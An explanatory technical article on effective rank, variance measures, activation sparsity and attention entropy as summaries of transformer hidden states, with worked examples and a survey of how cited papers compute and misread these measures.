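# Effective rank, sparsity, variance and attention entropy as measures of what happens inside transformers

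## Hidden states, attention weights and the numbers that summarise them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A running transformer produces millions of intermediate numbers, and effective rank, variance, activation sparsity and attention entropy each summarise some of them in a single figure. Researchers can compute all four without labels (known correct answers), and use them to describe what happens at different depths of a model, to compare models or answers, and to catch training runs that have gone wrong.

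### One token's path through the model

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text "The cat sat down", for example, has four tokens. The first step, the embedding, replaces each token, such as "sat", with a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors come from a table that holds one for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the vector, called the model's hidden size, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

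A stack of layers then changes this vector. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. The vector that represents "sat" after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

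A normalisation step before each block rescales a copy of the vector. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Normalisation does not rescale the residual stream itself, so hidden states can grow very long with depth while the blocks still receive inputs of a steady size.

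Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several parallel heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update "sat", a head takes the dot product of its query with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat" itself, and divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension. Softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using those weights and projects the result back to the hidden size. It doesn't use "down" because, in a model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

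The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times the hidden size, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the entries of the longer list after the nonlinear function, and "dimension" for the entries of any other vector. This distinction matters for sparsity.

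After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Most current language models follow this order, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Some run the attention and feed-forward blocks side by side, and others split the feed-forward block into many "experts", of which each token uses a few.

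### The hidden-state matrix and the attention table

Stack the hidden states of all tokens at one layer, one per row, and the result is a hidden-state matrix. With two coordinates in place of thousands, the example text might give:

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The | 7 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | −1 |
| sat | 6 | 0 |
| down | 4 | 2 |

The rows can come from one text or from several. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes one measure from the tokens inside a single prompt and another from a set of prompts, each represented by one averaged vector. The first measure describes how varied the tokens of a text are, and the second describes how far apart the model places different texts.

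The other raw object is the table of attention weights, one for each head:

| Attending token | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row sums to one, and the upper right is empty because later tokens are out of reach.

Hugging Face's widely used *Transformers* library can return the embeddings, the hidden states after each layer and the attention weights of every head after softmax, according to its documentation. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads thus yields 33 hidden-state matrices and 1,024 attention tables for each text. Attention weights are harder to obtain in large training runs, which mostly use FlashAttention, a fast implementation that never stores the full table of scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanism-Aligned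 Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that extracting even the largest score requires modified code or a second computation.

### Variance, singular values and entropy in two dimensions

To measure how far the four hidden states in the example spread, and in which directions, we first subtract the average row, (5, 1), from every row. This leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it averages over the coordinates of one token, whereas this step averages each coordinate over all tokens.

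The covariance matrix holds the average products of the centred coordinates. Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, the average of its squares, and the covariance between them, the average of their product, is 1.5. The two coordinates have equal variance, but the data are more spread out along one diagonal than the other. "The" and "cat" lie far from the centre on the rising diagonal, while "sat" and "down" lie closer to it on the falling one. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along these two directions, 4 on the rising diagonal and 1 on the falling one. They add up to 5, as do the two coordinate variances.

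Singular values are computed directly from the centred matrix. Each is the square root of the summed squares along one direction, which gives 4 and 2 here. Squaring them and dividing by the number of tokens gives the eigenvalues 4 and 1 again. Some programs divide by one less than the number of tokens, which scales all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. The match holds only for centred data. In the uncentred matrix, one direction accounts for 94% of the summed squares, compared with 80% after centring, because the average of the vectors is large.

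Shannon entropy turns such proportions into one number. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to one, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

in units called nats. Entropy is zero when one share is everything, and it peaks at ln n when n shares are equal. The eigenvalues 4 and 1 make shares of 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats; an even split would give 0.69. The singular values 4 and 2 make shares of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.64, so the same data look more even before squaring.

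The attention weights in a row already sum to 1, so their entropy can be computed directly. The row for "cat" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens, because its weight is split evenly between them. The row for "sat" has a similar entropy, 0.64 nats, even though 80% of its weight is on one of three tokens.

Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden states occupy, using the singular values of the hidden-state matrix or the eigenvalues of its covariance. Variance measures, also computed from the hidden-state matrix, describe how much of the variance lies along the leading directions. Activation sparsity describes a hidden state or a token's list of neuron activations. It is either the share of entries at or near zero or the degree to which magnitude is concentrated in a few entries. Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of a row of the attention table, usually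 averaged over many rows.

Unlike effective rank, sparsity depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the centred data in the example by 45 degrees, so that the diagonals become the axes, gives every vector one coordinate of exactly zero. This raises sparsity from zero to one half but leaves both eigenvalues unchanged. Elhage and colleagues, who set normalisation aside, observed that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The coordinates of a hidden state are therefore not special in principle. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a single neuron is more likely to mean something on its own, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

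### What researchers use the numbers for

Much of the work is descriptive. Skean and colleagues tracked several of these measures across every layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and of two models with other designs. They found that entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers of models trained to predict the next token, and called this drop a compression valley. Even so, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, group or rank texts.

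In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same 100 prompts. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had a much lower effective rank. It is unclear what this difference means for users. Across the eight models, neither effective rank nor the participation ratio, a related measure of how evenly variance is distributed, correlated significantly with scores on any of three benchmarks, but eight models are too few to settle whether a relationship exists.

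*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers within a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On science questions, average attention entropy barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Fluctuations in entropy over the course of an answer distinguished them better, and were larger in wrong answers.

Before a measure can be used as a warning, someone has to show that it changes when the model gets worse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) contrasts two recurring kinds of damage: rank collapse, in which token vectors become more alike, and entropy collapse, in which attention narrows to very few tokens and training can become unstable.

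Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately produced rank collapse in *Force without transmission*. They trained small transformers and then shrank the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past each block, to 2% of its normal strength. The token vectors converged on one direction and attention became almost uniform. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose to 1.73–1.94 nats above that of healthy networks, about the level of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

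So a low rank can occur in the middle of a healthy model as well as in a damaged one. Hofmann and Mäder could treat the low rank they found as damage because they had measured the loss and had healthy networks trained on the same data for comparison.

There is some evidence that spectral measures can give early warning of problems. Huang and colleagues deliberately degraded the arithmetic of FlashAttention during training and applied the same kind of singular-value measure to the changes in the model's parameters. In one run, the spectrum became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest similar monitoring for models already in use, where a sudden jump in effective rank might indicate unfamiliar or hostile input.

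### Correct numbers, misleading names

These measures are simple to calculate, but their names can mislead readers about what is being measured. Wang and colleagues describe one of their measures as feed-forward activation sparsity, but their formula counts the coordinates of the layer's output hidden state whose absolute value is below 0.01, and does not use the activations of feed-forward neurons. The term "effective rank" can also mislead. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, a set of learned parameters that is the same whatever text the model receives, so its findings do not carry over to hidden states without further evidence.

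A measure can also track something other than what the researcher intended. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 benchmarks by sparsity in the lowest layers, measured at the last token of each question. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.37. Differences that could be mistaken for properties of the tasks depended heavily on how each question ended, and the researchers declined to draw conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from them.

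In mixture-of-experts models, a small component called the router decides which experts process each token. Huang and colleagues show that adding the same vector to all of the router's parameter vectors can make them more similar without changing any routing decision. Engineers sometimes monitor this similarity as a sign of redundant experts, so it can be misleading. The average similarity is about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet the two models spread their routing probabilities equally evenly.

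Low attention entropy means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens, which may not be the ones that matter. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that low entropy neither identifies the attended content nor implies better performance. For example, a head has very low entropy if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token of every text, a common pattern known as an attention sink.

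Measurements also depend on when in training researchers take them. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) examines grokking, the sudden improvement of some networks on new data long after they have fitted their training data. Researchers often measure a network's structure at that moment, when effective rank is still changing. Such a measurement is accurate for that step of training but a poor guide to the network's final state.

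Even a measure with a proven link to damage can later stop tracking it. When Hofmann and Mäder restored the skip connection in their collapsed networks, the rank recovered in 42 of the copies, so they no longer met the definition of collapse. All 42 still ended with a loss 0.21–0.56 nats above that of a healthy network at the same step. The rank did not reveal this gap, some of which may be due to training time lost during the collapse.

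## How effective rank is computed and what changes it

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. It describes hidden states poorly because it counts every direction equally, even those along which the data barely vary. Data with variances of 100 and 0.0001 along two directions have a rank of 2, and so do data with variances of 100 along both. Effective rank also takes into account how evenly the variance is spread across directions, and falls towards 1 as the spread becomes more uneven.

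### From singular values to effective rank

The usual reference is *The Effective Rank* (2007) by Roy and Vetterli, who worked on signal-processing problems in which an algorithm adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they wanted a version that changes smoothly. For the centred four-token example, whose singular values are 4 and 2, their calculation runs as follows:

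1. Divide each singular value by their sum, 6. The shares are 0.667 and 0.333.
2. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is 0.637 nats.
3. Take the exponential of the entropy, which is 1.89.

The last step turns entropy into a count, because n equal shares have an entropy of ln n, and the exponential of ln n is n. A result of 1.89 means that the shares of the two singular values have the same entropy as 1.89 equal shares would. This count, called the singular-value effective rank, lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying the matrix by a constant, transposing it or rotating it leaves the value unchanged, so effective rank does not measure how long the hidden states are.

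They illustrated the measure with a correlation matrix for four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have a correlation of ρ and opposite variables have a correlation of ρ². The effective rank is 4 when ρ is 0, 3.08 when ρ is 0.5 and 1.49 when ρ is 0.9. The ordinary rank stays at 4 until ρ reaches 1.

Roy and Vetterli also used a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960 to interpret effective rank more concretely. Multiplying the coordinates of R independent random vectors in every combination, one from each vector, gives an array of Mᴿ numbers if each vector has M coordinates. Far fewer coefficients are enough to approximate this array, and for large R their number grows like the effective rank raised to the power R. The effective rank is therefore the average number of significant dimensions that each vector contributes.

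In this argument, the singular values are the variances of the random vectors. For hidden states, those variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. So "number of significant dimensions" fits the formula better when researchers apply it to the covariance matrix than when they apply it to the hidden-state matrix itself.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) nevertheless popularised the hidden-state version in *RankMe*, which applied it to vectors from image models to gauge the vectors' quality without labels. They used the matrix as the model produced it, without centring, and added 0.0000001 to each share for numerical stability. This changes the result by less than 1% in a matrix with 4,096 singular values. They advised using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because rank alone does not determine performance.

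### Measures computed from the eigenvalues

Other researchers start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data. They divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get its share of the variance, qᵢ. The covariance effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. It is 1.65 in the four-token example, where the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. In two more examples from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give an effective rank of 1.38, and variances of 1.2 and 0.8 give 1.96.

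Two related measures need no logarithms. With λ₁ as the largest eigenvalue and q₁ as its share,

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

stable rank = Σ λᵢ / λ₁ = 1 / q₁

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that these two and the covariance effective rank belong to one family. Rényi entropy is a generalisation of Shannon entropy with an adjustable order r:

H = ln(Σ qᵢʳ) / (1 − r)

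As r approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy, whose exponential is the covariance effective rank. At r = 2, it is −ln Σ qᵢ², and its exponential is the participation ratio. As r grows without limit, only the largest share matters. The entropy approaches −ln q₁, and its exponential is the stable rank. Raising the order puts more weight on the largest shares and never increases the entropy, so for every spectrum

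ordinary rank ≥ covariance effective rank ≥ participation ratio ≥ stable rank

All four are equal when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

The singular-value effective rank is outside this family because it computes shares from the singular values rather than their squares. For the same centred data, it is never smaller than the covariance effective rank, because squaring the singular values makes the shares more uneven, which lowers their entropy. For example, squaring turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1.

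Another common measure, the 95%-energy rank, is the smallest number of leading directions that account for at least 95% of the variance. The table shows all of these measures for centred data with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, whose covariance eigenvalues are in the ratio 100:1:1:1.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | number of nonzero singular values | 4 |
| Singular-value effective rank | exponential of the entropy of 10/13, 1/13, 1/13, 1/13 | 2.21 |
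| Covariance effective rank | exponential of the entropy of 100/103, 1/103, 1/103, 1/103 | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | 103² / 10,003 | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | 103 / 100 | 1.03 |
| 95%-energy rank | the leading direction alone holds 97% | 1 |

Participation ratio and stable rank are close when both are low. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proves that the stable rank lies between the square root of the participation ratio and the participation ratio. At a participation ratio of 1.06, the stable rank must be between 1.03 and 1.06, while at 400 it can be anywhere from 20 to 400.

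The singular-value and covariance versions can give very different results. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured both at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, which has a hidden size of 1,024. One direction held 99.5% of the variance. The covariance effective rank was 1.06, while the singular-value effective rank of the same centred data was 121.

A simplified spectrum shows how this can happen. Suppose one direction holds 99.5% of the variance and the other 1,023 share the remaining 0.5% equally. The covariance effective rank is then 1.07. Taking square roots raises the combined share of the 1,023 weak directions from 0.5% to 69%, and the singular-value effective rank is 227. Wang's figure is lower, at 121, because the real spectrum has a less even tail.

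### Which directions each measure can miss

Stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the total. It is 2 for eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and also for eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the covariance effective rank rises from 2 to 2.83 and the participation ratio from 2 to 2.67. Del Giudice considers stable rank too insensitive for most purposes, and recommends the covariance effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate.

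Because the measures are sensitive to different parts of the spectrum, some researchers combine them. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 small networks on artificial tasks and looked for runs whose representations collapsed to a single direction and stayed there. They required a final stable rank of at most 1.05 and a final singular-value effective rank of at most 1.5. The spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 would meet only the stable-rank condition, because its three weak directions raise the singular-value effective rank above 1.5.

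*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses singular-value effective rank to predict how compressible a weight matrix is. It rejects stable rank because that measure can stay near 1 even when many directions are active, if one singular value is much larger than the rest.

Directions with little variance can matter a great deal to a model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-2-7B, an open model that answered 97% of the questions in SciQ, a science test, correctly. Keeping only the 50 directions along which its representations varied most reduced accuracy to 31%, while removing those 50 left it at 97%. They were neither sufficient nor necessary for this task, so a measure that mostly reflects such high-variance directions can miss what the model relies on.

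Li and colleagues also describe the whole spectrum with a power-law decay exponent, α. They model the i-th eigenvalue as proportional to 1/iᵅ, so a larger α means that variance drops off faster. The exponent does not depend on hidden size the way rank does. At α = 1, for example, the participation ratio is 34 with 1,000 dimensions and 48 with 4,000. But α is only meaningful if the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, which the values 100, 1, 1, 1 do not. Garrido and colleagues argue that the assumption also fails when representations have collapsed.

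### One name for at least five quantities

"Effective rank" can refer to any of these measures except the decay exponent and ordinary rank. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio, *The Geometry of Ignorance* for stable rank, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) for the 95%-energy rank. *High-dimensional Contextual Bandit Problem without Sparsity* (2023), a statistics paper, uses it for both stable rank and the participation ratio in the same definition. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists other versions, including the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one.

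The choice of measure makes a large difference in practice. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B normally and measured its last layer. The singular-value effective rank of the centred data was 813, the 95%-energy rank was 690 and the covariance effective rank was 175. The 95%-energy rank has no fixed place in the ordering, since it is well above the covariance effective rank here but below every other measure in the table.

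Some of the confusion goes back to Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition of effective rank. It applies to the singular values of any matrix, but their examples included covariance matrices, whose singular values and eigenvalues are the same. The covariance effective rank and RankMe both follow this definition exactly, but the first applies it to a covariance matrix and the second to the hidden states.

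Li and colleagues confusingly call the covariance version RankMe. Their formula looks almost identical to the one Garrido and colleagues published because it denotes the eigenvalues by σ, the usual symbol for singular values. Numbers from the two papers are not comparable. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, avoids this problem by reporting RankMe and covariance effective rank separately, with a formula for each.

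Whether the singular values are squared also affects a theorem in *Layer by Layer*. The paper, by Skean and colleagues, states that effective rank is never greater than the exponential of matrix entropy, which is the entropy of the normalised squared singular values. If effective rank were also computed from squared values, the two would be equal by definition. But the proof in the February 2025 version uses unsquared values, and effective rank is then always at least as large as the exponential of matrix entropy. The singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 are a counterexample to the theorem, with an effective rank of 2.21 and an exponential of matrix entropy of 1.18.

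The error is in the scaling. The proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, but still treats each rescaled eigenvalue as the square of the corresponding rescaled singular value. This is possible only if exactly one singular value is nonzero. For example, the squares of 0.667 and 0.333 add up to 0.56, not 1.

A high entropy implies a large singular-value effective rank, but the rank can also be large when the entropy is very low, as the simplified 1,024-direction spectrum illustrates. Skean and colleagues reverse this implication when they conclude from the theorem that a large effective rank implies a high entropy. The entropy curves in their experiments do not depend on the theorem, because they calculated the entropy directly.

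### Centring and scaling

Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the spectrum removes the component that all tokens share. Without this step, the matrix of average products equals the covariance matrix plus the outer product of the average vector with itself. If the average vector is long, this extra term can dominate the spectrum. In the four-token example, centring raises the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.89 when it is computed from the singular values, and from 1.25 to 1.65 when it is computed from their squares.

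Centring can also lower the effective rank. Suppose the data have variances of 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions, and the mean vector has a squared length of 3 and points in the direction with the smaller variance. The uncentred values are then 4 and 4, which give an effective rank of 2. Centring changes the values to 4 and 1, which lowers the effective rank to 1.65.

In the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that centring raised the singular-value effective rank of the last layer from 771 to 823 but hardly changed that of layer 14. Centring had a more serious effect on trends. When Wang deliberately fine-tuned the model with too high a learning rate, effective rank computed with centring fell in all three runs, by between 4.7 and 16.4. Without centring, it rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two runs and fell by 1.5 in the third. Centring could therefore determine whether the rank appeared to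 fall, yet Wang notes that papers rarely report whether they used it.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes centring by subtracting each coordinate's average over inputs from centring by subtracting each input's average over coordinates. The two generally give different dimensionalities. LayerNorm centres only in the second way, so its output still needs centring across tokens before a covariance matrix is computed.

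Some researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which replaces the covariance matrix with a correlation matrix. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.06 before this step and 2 after it. *LAYERSCOPE* standardises coordinates in this way. Wang does not, arguing that differences in variance between coordinates are part of what the measure should detect. Del Giudice advises standardising variables with arbitrary or incompatible units, such as age and income, and otherwise deciding whether high-variance variables should count for more.

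Another drawback of standardising hidden states is that the effective rank then depends on the choice of coordinate axes. The four-token example has an effective rank of 1.65 with or without standardising, because its two coordinates have equal variance. If we first rotate it by 45 degrees, the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, and standardising gives an effective rank of 2. Without standardising, the effective rank is still 1.65 after the rotation. Rescaling each token's vector to the same length is a separate choice that can drastically change the measured rank of middle layers.

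### What the rows represent

A hidden-state matrix can contain every token of one text, one token from each of many texts, one average per text, or all the tokens of many texts. Effective rank measures a different kind of variety in each case.

Skean and colleagues call the matrix entropy of a single prompt's tokens "prompt entropy". The matrix has one row per token, and its rank cannot exceed its number of rows. A prompt of 30 tokens therefore has an effective rank of at most 30, or 29 after centring, even in a model with thousands of dimensions. Part of any difference in effective rank between a short and a long prompt may come from length alone.

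Dataset entropy, which Skean and colleagues compute from prompt averages, can change independently of prompt entropy. If a model gives every token in a prompt the same vector, but uses a different vector for each prompt, each prompt has an effective rank of 1, while the dataset may have a high one. If every prompt instead contains the same varied set of vectors, each prompt has a high effective rank, but all the averages are identical.

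Skean and colleagues derive a link between prompt entropy and dataset entropy, but their derivation leaves out the division by the sum of the eigenvalues that their definition of entropy includes. Under assumptions that make the prompt averages point in random directions, they find that prompts with the highest possible entropy lead to a higher dataset entropy than prompts with the lowest. This difference comes only from the lengths of the averaged vectors, so it disappears when the division is restored.

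Last tokens are another common choice. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses them because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can contain information about the entire sequence. The model also uses this vector to predict what comes next. Li and colleagues chose last tokens for similar reasons.

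The drawback of using the last token is that the word itself can affect the result. Cheng and colleagues cut their texts into 20-word sequences that did not have to end where a sentence ended, so their last tokens could be almost any word. Chun and colleagues used the last tokens of whole sentences, many of which presumably ended with a full stop. Some of the difference in variety between two such sets therefore comes from the last tokens themselves rather than from how the model represents the preceding text.

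Pooling all tokens, as Wang did with about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts, gives the matrix many more rows for the same computation. But it mixes variation within texts with variation between them, and neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. As a result, 31,000 pooled tokens can hold less information about the population of texts than 31,000 last tokens from separate texts.

### Too few rows lower the estimate

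With a limited number of rows, the participation ratio comes out too low. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule:

1 / measured value ≈ 1 / rows + 1 / columns + 1 / true value

The columns term matters in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of an animal's neurons. It drops out for a language model, since all the coordinates are available. If the data vary equally in all d dimensions, the true value is d, and N rows give a measured value of about

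d / (1 + d/N)

The table shows what the rule predicts when the true participation ratio is 1,024, in a model with 1,024 dimensions, and when it is 20.

| Rows | Measured value when the true value is 1,024 | Measured value when the true value is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 205 | 18.6 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 929 | 20.0 |
| 31,000 | 991 | 20.0 |

Small samples hardly affect low effective ranks but greatly reduce high ones, so they shrink the differences between layers or models. The true values in the table differ by a factor of 51, but the values measured from 256 rows differ by a factor of 11.

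The bias arises because the formula compares each row with itself. For centred rows z₁, z₂ and so on, the participation ratio equals

(Σᵢ |zᵢ|²)² / Σᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)²

The lower sum runs over all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the dot product of a row with itself is about d, and its square is about d². The dot product of two different rows averages zero, and its square averages only d. Rows paired with themselves therefore make up 80% of the lower sum when there are 256 rows and 1,024 dimensions, but only about 0.1% when there are a million rows.

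Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over combinations of different rows. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, their method recovered that value across a wide range of sample sizes. A small error remains when there are very few rows, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is still biased.

They then measured Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Its hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so by the rule above even perfectly even data would give a measured value of only about 432. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was far too low at every layer, although it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected version showed finer differences between layers that were not visible in the ordinary one.

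The rule assumes that all rows have similar lengths. Transformers often give a few tokens much longer vectors than the rest, so the rule is only a rough guide for raw hidden states. It also applies only to the participation ratio. Other measures of effective rank need their own checks, although none can exceed the number of rows.

As a check, *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* computes the same measure on random Gaussian data with the same numbers of rows and dimensions. The distribution these data are drawn from has equal variance in every direction, so any shortfall in their effective rank comes from sampling. Sampling also makes the large eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small, so Del Giudice recommends methods that pull the sample eigenvalues closer together before computing the rank.

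Sometimes the sample is too small to support any claim about the full population. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* estimates the 95%-energy rank of a covariance matrix of gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes. The estimated ranks were 96, 100 and 107 for three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with 200 texts per model. The leading directions in one half of the texts did not reliably match those in the other half, so the paper treats these ranks as descriptions of the samples only.

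Noise, in contrast, raises the estimate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token by its average hidden state over a limited number of contexts, which leaves some random error in every direction. Suppose the real data have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, and the error adds 0.01 in each of 1,000. The participation ratio then rises from 10 to 39. In the paper's models, the variance that produces this error differed by a factor of about 700 between training runs, so differences in their ranks could largely reflect noise.

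*Through the Looking Glass* reduces error by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing a covariance between them. The errors in the two halves are independent and tend to cancel, while the real variation appears in both. This problem is minor for individual hidden states, because a model given the same text twice produces almost exactly the same vectors.

### Linear rank and intrinsic dimension

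All of these measures count linear directions, so they can overstate the dimension of curved data. For example, the curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t is one-dimensional, because the single number t fixes each point. If t is spread evenly around the circle, all 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Every effective rank in the table of measures is then exactly 100, except the 95%-energy rank, which is 95.

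The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point within it. It can be higher or lower than the effective rank. For example, a flat cloud of points with variances of 100 and 1 along its two principal axes has an intrinsic dimension of 2 but a covariance effective rank of 1.06. Del Giudice stresses that neither number approximates the other, since intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on how unevenly the data are spread and effective rank doesn't account for their curvature.

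Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In D dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows roughly as that distance to the power D. You have to double the distance to enclose twice as many neighbours if the data are one-dimensional, but increase it by only 7% if they are ten-dimensional. Cheng and colleagues used a method of this kind that compares each point's distances to a nearer and a farther neighbour.

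Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five language models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, using samples of 10,000 sequences each. The hidden states had 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10. In most of the models, it peaked in the early-to-middle layers. The peak was much smaller when the words of the texts were shuffled, and it was absent in untrained models. This suggests that the peak reflects learned processing of meaningful language, not just the architecture.

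These estimates depend on how far apart the neighbours are. At very short distances, noise can make the data look higher-dimensional than they are, and at long distances, curvature distorts the result. Cheng and colleagues therefore varied the number of neighbours and looked for a range in which the estimate was stable. Chun and colleagues added noise to artificial data of known dimension and found that a popular method, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, gave values that were much too high. Their correction, applied to small neighbourhoods, recovered the true dimension.

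Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimensionality, whereas Skean and colleagues found a compression valley in the middle layers. Curvature alone probably does not explain the difference, because Chun and colleagues used a linear measure, the participation ratio, and also found that dimensionality rose towards the middle of Llama 3 and then fell. Both Cheng and Chun and their colleagues used the last tokens of many texts, whereas prompt entropy covers all the tokens of one text, without centring. The same middle layers could produce both results by making the tokens within a text look alike while keeping different texts far apart.

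## Why middle layers often look low-rank

Many language models look low-rank in their middle layers when researchers measure all the tokens of a text together. The evidence suggests that the main cause is one token, usually the first, whose vector is so long that it hides the variety among the others. The tokens may also become somewhat more alike in these layers because the model discards unneeded detail.

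### Low entropy and useful vectors in the same layers

Skean and colleagues (ICML 2025) compared several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and its tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Mamba also predicts the next token, but carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

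They compared layers on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten involved classifying texts, nine rating the similarity of sentences, six grouping texts, four ranking them and three deciding whether two texts match. The best layer was often about halfway through the model, and its average score was 2 to 16 percentage points higher than the last layer's.

On passages from Wikipedia, the compression valley, the mid-layer drop in matrix entropy, was deeper in larger Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Their entropy rose again towards the last layer. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. AIM, an image model that predicts the patches of a picture one after another, also had a valley. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the accuracy of four image transformers with other training objectives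 kept improving towards the last layer.

Skean and colleagues interpreted the valley as useful compression. In their view, training a model to predict what comes next makes its middle layers filter out noise and keep what matters, which gives them better vectors for comparing texts. But the middle layers of BERT and Mamba also outperformed their last layers without a comparable valley, so a model doesn't need one to have good middle layers. The paper also mentions another possible explanation, that the last layer does worse because it specialises in the training objective.

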